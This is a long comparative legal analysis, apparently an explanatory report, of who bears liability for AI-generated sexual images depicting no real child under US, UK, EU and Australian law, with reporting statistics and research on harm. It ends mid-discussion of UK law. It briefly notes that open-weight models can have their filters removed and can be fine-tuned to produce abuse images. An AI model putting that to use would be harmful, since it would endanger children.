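# Who is liable when AI generates an unlawful image that depicts no real person: the United States, United Kingdom, European Union, Japan and Australia compared

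## Synthetic images, the people involved in making them, and the reasons for banning them

Criminal law on sexual images of children developed mainly around photographs. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a child, and everyone who passes it on harms the child further. Many countries also forbid some sexual images of children who do not exist, including drawings, computer graphics and, in recent years, pictures that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes from a typed description. Some forbid obscene or extreme images of fictional adults too. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Australia differ over which images they ban and who is liable for an unlawful one: the person who asked for it, someone who altered the software, the company that built the software, or the service that stores the result.

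Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) ordinarily means records of real abuse. Many writers now also use the term for synthetic images, so readers can easily lose track of whether a claim concerns a real child.

### Three kinds of image

A fully synthetic image is made by a model and depicts no identifiable real person. Any child it shows does not exist, so the police could not find them.

A deepfake, by contrast, depicts someone identifiable, such as a pupil whose classmate has altered her photograph. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for camera images edited with AI. For liability, though, how the image was made matters less than whether it shows an identifiable person. A child who is recognisable in an entirely generated picture has the same complaint as one whose photograph somebody edited.

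Some fully synthetic images depict no real person but come from models trained partly on records of real abuse. A viewer cannot tell this by looking at the image, and it does not usually change the result under the two basic legal tests. An appearance test depends only on whether the image seems to show a child, while a real-child test depends on whether the child depicted exists. The model's training history matters more to the reasons for having a ban, and to lawsuits by people whose abuse images turned up in training data.

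### How a model works, and the five actors around it

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. The most common type, the diffusion model, starts from random visual noise and removes it in small steps, each of which brings the picture closer to the description. Its developer trains it to do this on a very large number of captioned pictures, sometimes billions. Training adjusts a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model associates words with visual patterns. Deleting a picture from the dataset after training therefore does not change the model.

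A model trained only on lawful images may still produce unlawful ones. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that a model trained on lawful pictures of children and lawful adult sexual material may be able to combine the two. Developers therefore need safeguards on what the model produces as well as filters on its training data.

The developer of a general-purpose model selects the training data, trains the model and decides how to release it. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can refuse requests, block outputs and close accounts. If it publishes the weights (an open-weight release), anyone can run the model on their own computer and remove the filters, and the developer cannot recall it.

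Someone else may then adapt the model by training it further on a smaller set of pictures, which is called fine-tuning. This produces either a changed model or a small add-on file that other people can load alongside the original. Most adaptation has an innocent purpose, such as imitating a drawing style. A few people do it to produce abuse images, and a generator built for that purpose is far easier to legislate against than a model with thousands of lawful uses.

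Hosts store and distribute model files, pictures or both, supplied by others. The user at home is the person most directly involved with the image. The user types the request, keeps the result, and is often the only person who knows it exists.

The fifth actor is the safety tester, who checks whether a model will produce unlawful images. The most direct test is to ask the model for one, but if the model produces it, the tester may have made and possessed an illegal image. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) calls the restrictions on access to such material "ethical and necessary", and adds that they complicate the work of people who build and assess safeguards.

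One person or company can fill several of these roles. A company that runs its own image service is a developer, may be a host, and presumably tests its model. A hobbyist may adapt a model and then be its only user.

### The mental element, secondary liability and safe harbours

Liability can mean a criminal conviction, an order to compensate someone who sues, or a fine from a regulator. Criminal liability is generally the hardest to establish, because the prosecutor must usually prove a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. People act intentionally when they mean to bring about a result, and knowingly when they are aware of the relevant facts. They are reckless, roughly, when they see a risk and unreasonably take it.

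A user who types an explicit request intends the image. The model's developer may know that, statistically, some user will try this, without knowing who, when, or whether the attempt will succeed. Whether such general awareness is enough for guilt depends on the offence and the country.

Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging an offence that someone else commits. A person who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, is liable in this way, but the shop that sold the ladder is not guilty merely because burglars use ladders. Because this liability normally depends on the other person's offence, a developer cannot ordinarily be an accomplice to making a fictional image that a country allows the user to make.

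A safe harbour is a rule that protects defined conduct from liability if certain conditions are met. It might protect a host that removes unlawful files once it learns of them, or an authorised tester who follows a set procedure. Someone who doesn't meet the conditions loses that protection, but the prosecutor or claimant still has to prove the case against them.

### What the counts cover

Nobody knows how many fully synthetic abuse images exist. The most detailed public counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that searches for abuse material online and works to remove it. Its 2024 figures are in *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. Its 2025 figures are in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and, for still images, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

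| AI-generated material that the IWF assessed as criminal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic material | 193 | 491 |
| Realistic images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images among them | about 7,050 | 4,586 |
| Non-photographic items ("prohibited images") | 581 | 82 |

"Realistic" here means realistic enough for UK law to treat the item like a photograph. Prohibited images are drawings, cartoons and obvious computer graphics, which fall under a separate statute. The still-image figure for 2024 was calculated by subtraction and is slightly uncertain, because the IWF's later two-year total of 15,036 implies 7,007 realistic items for 2024, 56 fewer than the IWF first published.

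IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports a 14% rise from 2024 to 2025. That is correct for the total, but still images fell by about a third while videos surged. Still images have since begun to rise again. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) gives 6,310 images for the first six months of 2026, which is 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025 but fewer than the still images counted in all of 2024. (Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, puts the 2025 figure at 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the annual data. Neither source explains the gap.)

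Some of this movement probably reflects how material is found rather than how much exists. The IWF notes that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and on what the public reports. *‘Infinite violations’* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the analysts cannot enter encrypted spaces or pass paywalls. It also says that an item is labelled as AI if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim says it is AI, or its creator has given information about how AI was involved. A flawless synthetic image with no such information from a victim or creator may therefore be counted as a photograph, and the count will miss more synthetic images as the models improve.

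For the law on images that depict no real person, the largest gap is that the IWF does not publish separate figures for fully synthetic images and deepfakes. Its analysts often see new images of known victims, so some of the 8,029 items from 2025 certainly depict real children, but the proportion is unknown. A separate service, Report Remove, lets children report sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives a figure of 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Those reports concern real children by definition, though some of the fakes may have been made without AI.

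### The reasons for banning an image of nobody

Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven categories of harm from AI-made abuse material. Several of the most concrete, such as teenagers making sexual images of their classmates, involve an identifiable victim. These harms are good reasons for a law on deepfakes, but a ban on fully synthetic images needs a different justification.

One possible reason for a ban is grooming. An offender may show a child sexual images to make abuse seem normal, and images of an invented child can serve that purpose as well as images of a real one. Child-protection organisations report that offenders use manipulated and fully synthetic images in this way. The available figures, however, mostly concern threats. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that 11% of reports of financial sexual extortion with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual imagery of the child. *Position*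 cites a 2025 Australian survey of young people in which 41% of sexual extortion victims said the material had been digitally manipulated. Such blackmail works because the picture resembles the victim, so these figures are weak evidence about pictures that resemble nobody. A legislature can also punish the grooming itself without banning every image that might assist it, an objection that carried weight with the US Supreme Court in 2002.

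A more direct argument for a ban is the burden on investigators. When an image looks real, they have to find out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing, which leaves less time to help real children if the image turns out to be synthetic. The factual premise is sound, since the IWF says that even its trained analysts cannot tell the most convincing synthetic images from real ones. The analysts used to mention an over-polished look as a clue, but in 2025 they found that it no longer applied.

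The size of the burden is much less clear. AI images made up only 1% of the abuse images that the IWF acted on in 2025. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, counts more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026), by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, explains that Amazon had been scanning data for training its models against a list of known abuse images. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that its deliberately broad matching produced many false positives. For months, newspapers and a Senate press release had treated the reports as a surge in synthetic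 images.

Excluding Amazon, NCMEC counted just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material, more than 145,000 of users altering existing abuse files with AI tools, and more than 133,000 in which the role of AI was unclear. Because so many reports are unclear, the strain that fully synthetic images place on investigators could be small or considerable. The counts also do not measure investigators' time. The argument applies only to realistic images, because investigators would not search for a child depicted in a cartoon.

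### Do such images increase offending or replace it?

The most disputed reason for a ban is that these images lead people to abuse children. In the IWF release of March 2026, a deputy director of Britain's National Crime Agency says that AI-made material "fuels and escalates offending", but gives no evidence. Researchers looking for evidence disagree about what they have found.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues set out the argument that using synthetic images can lead to escalation. A person may grow used to one kind of material and look for something more extreme. Someone with a sexual interest in children who has so far held back may start using synthetic images because they think no one is harmed, and may then meet online communities that approve. The paper cites a 2022 study of CSAM users in which those who used more material, or more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children.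 That study was not about synthetic images, however, and the association might mean only that people with stronger interests are more likely both to use such material heavily and to seek contact.

The opposing view is that fictional images can substitute for offending. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri argued in 2018, before the current models, that material involving no real child might not be inherently harmful and might in some cases prevent offences. Some population-level studies have also found lower rates of sexual offending where pornography became easier to get. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. That is a fair objection, but it largely applies to the correlation supporting their own view too.

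In *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) applied a standard model of sexual offending, under which an offence requires both a motive and something that facilitates acting on it. Under this model, fictional material might make offending more likely by heightening arousal and fostering permissive beliefs, or less likely by providing release and so weakening the motive. Their review concluded that there was too little data to choose between these predictions.

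In a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same*, Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin (2025) analysed anonymous answers from 2,949 users of a darknet forum. About 40% said they viewed only fictional material, and nearly all the rest said they viewed both fictional and real material. Of those who viewed only fictional material, 0.5% reported offline sexual contact with a child, compared with 7.9% of those who viewed both.

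This counts against the idea that everyone who views fictional material is on the way to contact offending, but it does not establish substitution. The two groups differed to begin with, as the mixed group held much stronger beliefs excusing offences. People who view only fictional material may have been less likely to offend anyway. The poster also lacks a comparison group that viewed neither kind of material, which would be needed to judge a ban. Almost everyone who viewed real material also viewed fictional material, so escalation remains possible, but the data were collected at one moment and cannot show which came first.

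Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, surveyed people attracted to children. Among 733 respondents, use of fictional material was associated with greater self-reported willingness to offend, but not once other factors were taken into account. Permissive attitudes towards sex between adults and children still predicted greater willingness, and sexual satisfaction predicted lower willingness.

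On the present evidence, neither side has proved its case. Both studies rely on self-reports and define "fictional material" broadly, so it is unclear how far their results apply to photorealistic images made to order. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Ó Ciardha and colleagues place it on those who call the material harmless, and point out that private, unlimited use is nothing like the supervised doses of a drug programme. They leave room, however, for research into carefully controlled material that neither depicts real children nor derives from them. Someone who thinks the state must justify a criminal prohibition with evidence of harm would place the burden on those who want the ban.

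### Abuse images in training data

The link between synthetic images and real abuse is firmest where the model was trained on images of that abuse. The best-known evidence comes from *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published in December 2023. David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B, an open dataset of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight model, were trained on data from it. Thiel identified more than 1,000 abuse images by hashing, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known material. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the check covered only a subset of the files, so the true number was likely higher.

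A thousand pictures are a tiny fraction of five billion, and it is uncertain how much they added to what any model could do. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Thiel, describes their contribution only as possible. The size of that contribution matters little for the people in the pictures, because a company or a volunteer group had put the record of their abuse to a new use. Thiel urged anyone holding a dataset built from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and called on legitimate platforms to stop offering the older Stable Diffusion models for download (Fortune, 2023).

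LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found, by matching the dataset against lists from the IWF and other partners. This method cannot detect material that is missing from those lists.

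Scanning before training has also become more common. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) reports that Amazon removed suspected material before it trained its models, and NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports about abuse images in training data from other sources in 2025. Not all developers scan their data, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues observe that many models from before such filtering remain easy to obtain. People who adapt models on images of known victims recreate the problem, even if the original developer scanned its training data.

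This reason for banning fully synthetic images is strong if the model's training data included abuse images, but does not apply if the data were clean, even though the two models might produce identical pictures. A court would have to investigate the software's history to know which case applied. Rules on datasets and model files address the wrong more directly than a rule on each picture.

### Public morality

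The remaining argument is that some images are wrong to make or enjoy even if no child is or could be harmed, and that the law may express a community's refusal to tolerate them. Of these arguments, only this one comfortably covers a crude cartoon, and it is the main one available for banning obscene images of fictional adults.

Evidence cannot settle whether a moral judgement is right, but it can show whether people share it, and there is little such evidence here. The IWF release reports a March 2026 poll in which 82% of 2,204 British adults wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design. That is a view about products, and supporters of substitution could hold it too. Lievesley and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public sees written material as less harmful than images because it has no direct victim. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report a 2024 British survey in which 40% of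 adults were either unsure whether AI-made abuse material was legal or convinced that it was. People who are confused about the law may still strongly disapprove of the material.

Many people have a deeper objection, which is that the criminal law should punish harm to others and leave private fantasy alone, however repellent. Countries that accept morality as a sufficient reason for a ban can prohibit both drawings and photorealistic images. Countries that require harm must rely on the other arguments, which vary greatly in strength between cartoons, photorealistic images of invented people, and the output of models trained on images of real abuse.

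## United States: obscenity law and the constitutional protection of fictional images

US obscenity law bans some sexual images because communities find them morally intolerable, and it applies to drawings as well as photographs. Child pornography law (federal statutes still use that term for CSAM) is based on the harm done to real children in making the images. Since a fully synthetic image shows no real child, prosecutors mostly have to rely on obscenity law, which works well against people who send or sell such images but poorly against people who keep them at home.

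The limits come from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, including pictures, from restriction by Congress and the states. A defendant can argue that a statute is invalid in general (a facial challenge) or only as applied to what he did (an as-applied challenge). The most important decision on AI images so far, *United States v. Anderegg*, is an as-applied ruling that a federal appeals court issued in August 2026. The opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces, builds on five Supreme Court cases.

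### Obscenity, real children and the home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film, which officers had found in his house while searching for evidence of illegal betting. It held that the government may not dictate what people read or watch in private at home, and that Georgia could not justify its law as a way to protect the man's mind. But states kept broad power over obscenity outside the home, and the Court noted in a footnote that there might be compelling reasons to ban possession of some other materials. In the early 1970s, it added that nobody has a right to buy obscene material, import it for private use or carry it across state lines.

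*Miller v. California* (1973) supplied the definition of obscenity that courts still use. Material is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Judged as a whole and by the standards of the community, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, which means roughly a shameful or morbid one.
2. It shows sexual conduct, of a type that the law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way.
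3. As a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries apply local standards to the first two conditions, so the same picture could be obscene in one district and lawful in another. The test is the same whether or not the person in the picture exists.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that child pornography made with real children has no First Amendment protection, whether or not it is obscene. The defendant had sold two films of young boys to an undercover officer and was prosecuted under a state law that did not require the material to be obscene. The justices upheld the law because making such films abuses children, the films are a lasting record of the abuse, their circulation adds to the harm, and sales give people a financial reason to make more. They also thought the material had almost no value.

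*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court held that Ohio could punish possession because it was trying to protect victims and destroy a market, not to control what he thought.

### The arguments the Supreme Court rejected in 2002

Congress had already tried to ban synthetic images. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the definition of child pornography to any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The image did not have to be obscene, and the wording could cover a film of *Romeo and Juliet*. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, brought a facial challenge, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*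 (2002).

The majority read *Ferber* as a case about how people had made the films, not about what the films showed. If no child took part, the reasons for the *Ferber* rule fell away. The government then offered four other reasons for the ban, and the Court accepted none of them:

- Offenders might use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government cannot keep material from adults because a child might be shown it, and that this law was not narrowly drawn for that purpose.
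- The images might whet the appetites of people attracted to children. The Court saw only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse, and said that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban on speech.
- A ban would help to eliminate the market in real material. The Court found this implausible: if virtual images were perfect substitutes, they would drive the real ones out, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer image would do.
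- Realistic fakes would make it hard to prosecute people over real images. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

The Court's prediction that synthetic images would replace real ones has not been fairly tested, because sending an obscene synthetic image is still a crime and an offender gains little legal safety by switching. AI images made up a small share of the IWF's 2025 figures, which at least shows that real material has not disappeared.

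The ruling did not cover altered photographs of identifiable children, because the challengers had not contested that part of the statute. The Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children". Deepfakes of children therefore raise a different constitutional question from fully synthetic images.

### What Congress did next

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which took two approaches. The first kept a ban that does not require obscenity but narrowed its wording. Under section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code, a computer-generated image now counts as child pornography if it is "indistinguishable from" an image of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the minor was real. This category excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings but can include photorealistic AI images.

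A person accused of distributing or possessing such an image has a defence if he proves that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. In 2002 the Court said that making a defendant prove his speech was lawful raised serious constitutional difficulties, and it has not ruled on whether the narrower wording resolves them. Congress could not have had AI in mind when it wrote this defence. If a model's training data included photographs of abuse, a prosecutor could argue that its output was produced using real children.

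The other response was a new offence, section 1466A, which covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including cartoons and computer-generated pictures. Only two of its four main parts require the image to be obscene.

| Part of section 1466A | What the person does | What the image shows | Obscenity required? | Prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Produces, distributes, receives, or possesses with intent to distribute | A minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct | Yes | 5 to 20 years |
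| (a)(2) | The same | What is, or appears to be, a minor engaging in one of a list of more graphic acts | No, only a lack of serious value | 5 to 20 years |
| (b)(1) | Possesses | As in (a)(1) | Yes | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12 |
| (b)(2) | Possesses | As in (a)(2) | No, only a lack of serious value | As in (b)(1) |

For all four parts, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted knowingly, but need not prove that the minor exists. The prosecutor must also prove a link to interstate or foreign commerce or to federal territory, which is easy when the defendant used a computer or the internet. Someone who possessed fewer than three images has a defence if he promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. There is no exemption for safety testing.

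Parts (a)(2) and (b)(2) are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge because they include only the last condition of the *Miller* test and reuse the "appears to be" wording that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. A federal judge in Iowa held them overbroad in *United States v. Handley* (2008), a case about Japanese comics. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a facial challenge to (a)(2) in *United States v. Dean* (2011). Prosecutors can avoid the dispute by charging under the parts that require obscenity, as they did in *Anderegg*.

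### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Instagram, told NCMEC that an account had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Judge Lee (2026) set out the allegations in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, and no jury has yet considered them. Prosecutors say Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of images of young children, many of them sexually explicit. They charged him with producing obscene images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. They concede that no image depicts, or can be linked to, an actual child.

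The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and allowed the other three charges to proceed. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal. The panel held that section 1466A(b)(1) is unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's possession of obscene synthetic images in his home.

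The government tried to distinguish *Stanley* partly by arguing that Anderegg's possession involved interstate commerce, since his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The commerce requirement mainly gives Congress the power to legislate and has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The later cases that narrowed *Stanley* all involved importing, transporting or distributing material, whereas the government had conceded that this charge depended solely on possession at home.

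The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. It relied on *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Supreme Court said that the government may not criminalise mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". The panel read this as the usual contrast between obscenity and child pornography rather than a new limit on *Stanley*. The decision in *Stanley* had depended on the films being in a private home, whatever their content.

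The remaining question was whether obscene synthetic images are similar enough to records of real abuse for *Osborne* to apply. The government argued that they are, because both endanger real children, and added that the 2002 decision concerned a law with no obscenity requirement. The panel replied that the Supreme Court had already considered and rejected each danger the government named.

The judges accepted that abusers show such images to children to groom them, and that realistic images may be more dangerous than the cartoons of 2002, but they still felt bound by the earlier ruling. The Supreme Court had left open the argument that the images normalise abuse, if there was proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" with harm. The panel found that the government's brief repeated the arguments it had made in *Free Speech Coalition*. The panel's own review of the research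 was inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside their offence, but in 2012 it had said that viewing child pornography does not by itself appear to cause sex offences.

The government's market argument failed for the same reason as in 2002. Its remaining argument was that such images hinder enforcement, because juries might doubt whether any image shows a real child and investigators might waste time looking for children who do not exist. Technology has changed this argument the most, and the judges admitted to "some misgivings" about rejecting it. But the Supreme Court had said in 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, that dramatic changes in technology do not cause precedents to lapse.

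The panel's reasoning is perhaps most open to attack where it applies the 2002 ruling to obscene images. That ruling concerned speech that the First Amendment protected everywhere, in shops as well as at home. Obscene material has no general protection, so a weaker reason is arguably enough to ban it. But the right in *Stanley* does not depend on the material being protected, and the footnote that left room for exceptions referred to compelling reasons. If the risk of grooming could not justify the 1996 ban, an appeals court could hardly call that risk a compelling reason without new evidence.

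Lee also wrote a concurrence, which one of the other two judges joined, saying that lower courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance "if an appropriate case should arise". He recalled that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice Thomas had written that if technology ever made laws against real child pornography unenforceable, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, technology may have reached that point. He cited evidence from NCMEC about the burden on investigators, though NCMEC's later figures do not establish how heavy that burden is.

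The concurrence also raises an argument the government had not made. LAW.co reproduces Lee's observation that a major training dataset contained hundreds of abuse images. He reasoned that if demand for synthetic images creates demand for real ones to train on, the concern about markets in *Osborne* applies again. This seems stronger than the government's arguments because it connects a synthetic image to a real victim. A prosecutor would still need evidence that people seek out or make abuse images for training, and the record in *Anderegg* contained too little to decide the point.

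*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) agrees that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The government could ask the full Seventh Circuit to rehear the case or ask the Supreme Court to take it (a petition for certiorari). The normal 90 days for a petition ended on 23 November 2026, but a justice can extend the period by up to 60 days, and a timely request for rehearing restarts it. It is unclear whether the government has taken either step.

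### United States v. Seaton

Ten months before *Anderegg*, another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction over images that were not realistic. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), officers had found three anime images of minors on the defendant's computer, along with a large cache of deleted child pornography. A jury convicted him of receiving the obscene anime images under section 1466A(a)(1) and of possessing the other material under a different statute.

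Seaton argued that the government could not constitutionally punish him over drawings of children who do not exist. The judges replied that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional, and that *Free Speech Coalition* concerned a law that did not require the images to be obscene. They also held that a reasonable jury could find these drawings obscene and unlike the books and films Seaton cited to defend them.

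This result is compatible with *Anderegg*, where the possession charge failed even though the law required the images to be obscene. Seaton's crime was receiving the images, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a right to receive obscene material from others. The Eighth Circuit did not discuss *Stanley*, but it relied on its own 2019 decision in *United States v. Buie*, which rejected a facial challenge to the ban on possession. *Buie* still allows an as-applied ruling like Anderegg's, since a law can be valid in general and still not apply inside someone's home.

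On 16 December 2025, the appeals court refused to rehear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Seaton's lawyers then petitioned the Supreme Court, stressing that the conviction concerned a hand-drawn cartoon "involving no real or real looking person" (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). On 27 March 2026, the government waived its right to respond unless the Court asked for a response (Solicitor General, 2026, *Waiver*).

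It is unclear what the Court did with the petition, No. 25-7088. It apparently had not taken the case by August, because Lee's concurrence in *Anderegg* requested guidance without mentioning that the Court had agreed to hear it. A refusal would not mean that the justices approved of the conviction. A case about drawings would have been poorly suited to resolving the questions in *Anderegg* because nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph of a child who needs rescuing.

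### State laws

Most criminal prosecutions in the United States take place under state law, and by 2025 more than 40 states had laws against some form of AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material. Some of these laws, however, cover only images of identifiable children, which makes them the safest constitutionally but means they do not apply to fully synthetic images.

Other states rely on obscenity law. Since September 2025, Texas has made it a crime to possess or promote obscene material that appears to depict a child, whether the image shows an actual child, is a cartoon or comes from AI. Illinois and Wisconsin have offences covering obscene depictions of a "purported child", who may or may not exist. These laws should survive a constitutional challenge when a state prosecutes someone for sending or selling an image. But *Stanley*, itself a case about a state law, is as much of an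 obstacle to prosecuting someone for merely keeping an image at home as it was for the federal government.

WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes *Anderegg* as a potential constitutional test for Texas law. The test will be indirect because Texas is outside the Seventh Circuit. Even state courts within the circuit, such as those in Illinois and Wisconsin, may disagree with a federal appeals court's interpretation of Supreme Court decisions, though they must follow the decisions themselves.

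Florida went further in 2024 by making it an offence to possess or create "generated child pornography". The law covers images of a fictitious person whom a reasonable viewer would take for a real child, even if the images are not obscene. This is close to the federal "indistinguishable" test, but Florida did not copy the federal defence. The law is more exposed to constitutional challenge than the Texas law, because *Free Speech Coalition* protects non-obscene images of fictional children outside the home as well as inside it. Florida would have to persuade a court that photorealism justifies a ban, as Justice Thomas suggested it might one day, and only the Supreme Court can settle that question.

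### What a user risks

Users have the most legal protection when they keep an obscene, fully synthetic image at home, but that protection is limited. *Anderegg* binds federal courts in only three states, so prosecutors elsewhere can still bring the charge and argue that the Seventh Circuit was wrong. The ruling also does not address images stored on a company's servers, where a claim to the privacy of the home would be harder to make.

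The same person probably committed a more serious offence by making the image. Producing an obscene image carries a minimum of five years in prison, while possessing one carries no minimum. The trial judge refused to dismiss the production charge against Anderegg, and the appeal to the Seventh Circuit did not cover that refusal. A person may therefore be imprisoned for making an image even if he has a constitutional right to keep it on his laptop.

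The largest open question for users is whether that can be right. The argument for the production charge is that *Stanley* protected possession and the freedom to read and watch, and that the Court has refused to extend it to a right to obtain obscene material. But those refusals concerned films and pictures that moved between people or across borders. In a 1971 dissent, Justice Black mocked the narrowing of *Stanley* by predicting that it would survive only for a man who wrote salacious books in his attic, printed them in his basement and read them in his living room. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and shows the results to nobody is in nearly the same position. A court that took *Stanley* seriously might find it hard to protect that person's possession of the images while punishing their production.

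Downloading an image that somebody else made is riskier because it counts as receiving, which carries the same five-year minimum sentence, and *Seaton* shows that even a cartoon can be enough. A user of an online image generator might also face a receiving charge, since the company's computer makes the picture and sends it to the user.

Liability is clearest when a person distributes an obscene synthetic image, because none of these decisions protects that conduct. Sending such an image to a child can bring a further charge. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court upheld a separate provision of the PROTECT Act that punishes people who offer or request material while presenting it as child pornography involving a real child. A user who advertises a synthetic image as genuine can therefore commit a crime even if the image is not obscene and the child never existed.

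Under *Hamling v. United States* (1974), a prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the nature of the material, but not that he knew it was legally obscene. The user must therefore guess how a local jury will apply *Miller*. If the image is photorealistic but not obscene, he may still face a charge under the "indistinguishable" definition and have to prove that nobody used a real child to produce it. That should be easier for someone who kept a record of how he made the image than for someone who found it online.

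The law is more lenient on images of fictional adults. Federal law prohibits sending or selling obscene images across state lines, or producing them for that purpose, whether they are AI images or films. No general federal offence covers making an obscene image of a fictional adult for oneself or keeping it at home, and the First Amendment fully protects images that are not obscene.

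## United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union: a fictional child treated as a child

The right to keep obscene material at home, which defeated the possession charge against Anderegg, has no equivalent in the United Kingdom or Australia. Both countries punish people for possessing sexual images of children who do not exist, even in private, and a realistic image does not have to be obscene. European Union law requires member states to ban realistic images too, but leaves them some choice over images that a person makes and keeps privately. (Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU criminal law, is not bound.)

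All three systems use an appearance test, so a prosecutor need not identify the child or prove that there was one. They differ in how realistic the image must be. The main British offences require something that looks like a photograph of a child. Australian law requires only a representation, which can be a cartoon, of a person who seems to be under 18. The EU definition covers "realistic images", which leaves most drawings to national law.

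### The pseudo-photograph rule in the United Kingdom

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child. Parliament extended it to pseudo-photographs in 1994, when the concern was computer-edited pictures. A pseudo-photograph is an image, made by computer graphics or any other means, that "appears to be a photograph". The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) confirms that this includes images made by AI.

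A separate rule treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child, meaning someone under 18, if that is the impression it gives. The rule still applies when some of the physical features are those of an adult, provided the predominant impression is of a child. With a genuine photograph, the court has to decide how old the person was, but an invented person has no age, so the court can judge only the impression the image gives.

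The Act does not define "indecent". Magistrates and juries apply recognised standards of propriety, and an image can be indecent without showing sexual activity. This threshold is much lower than the American threshold for obscenity, and artistic value is no defence.

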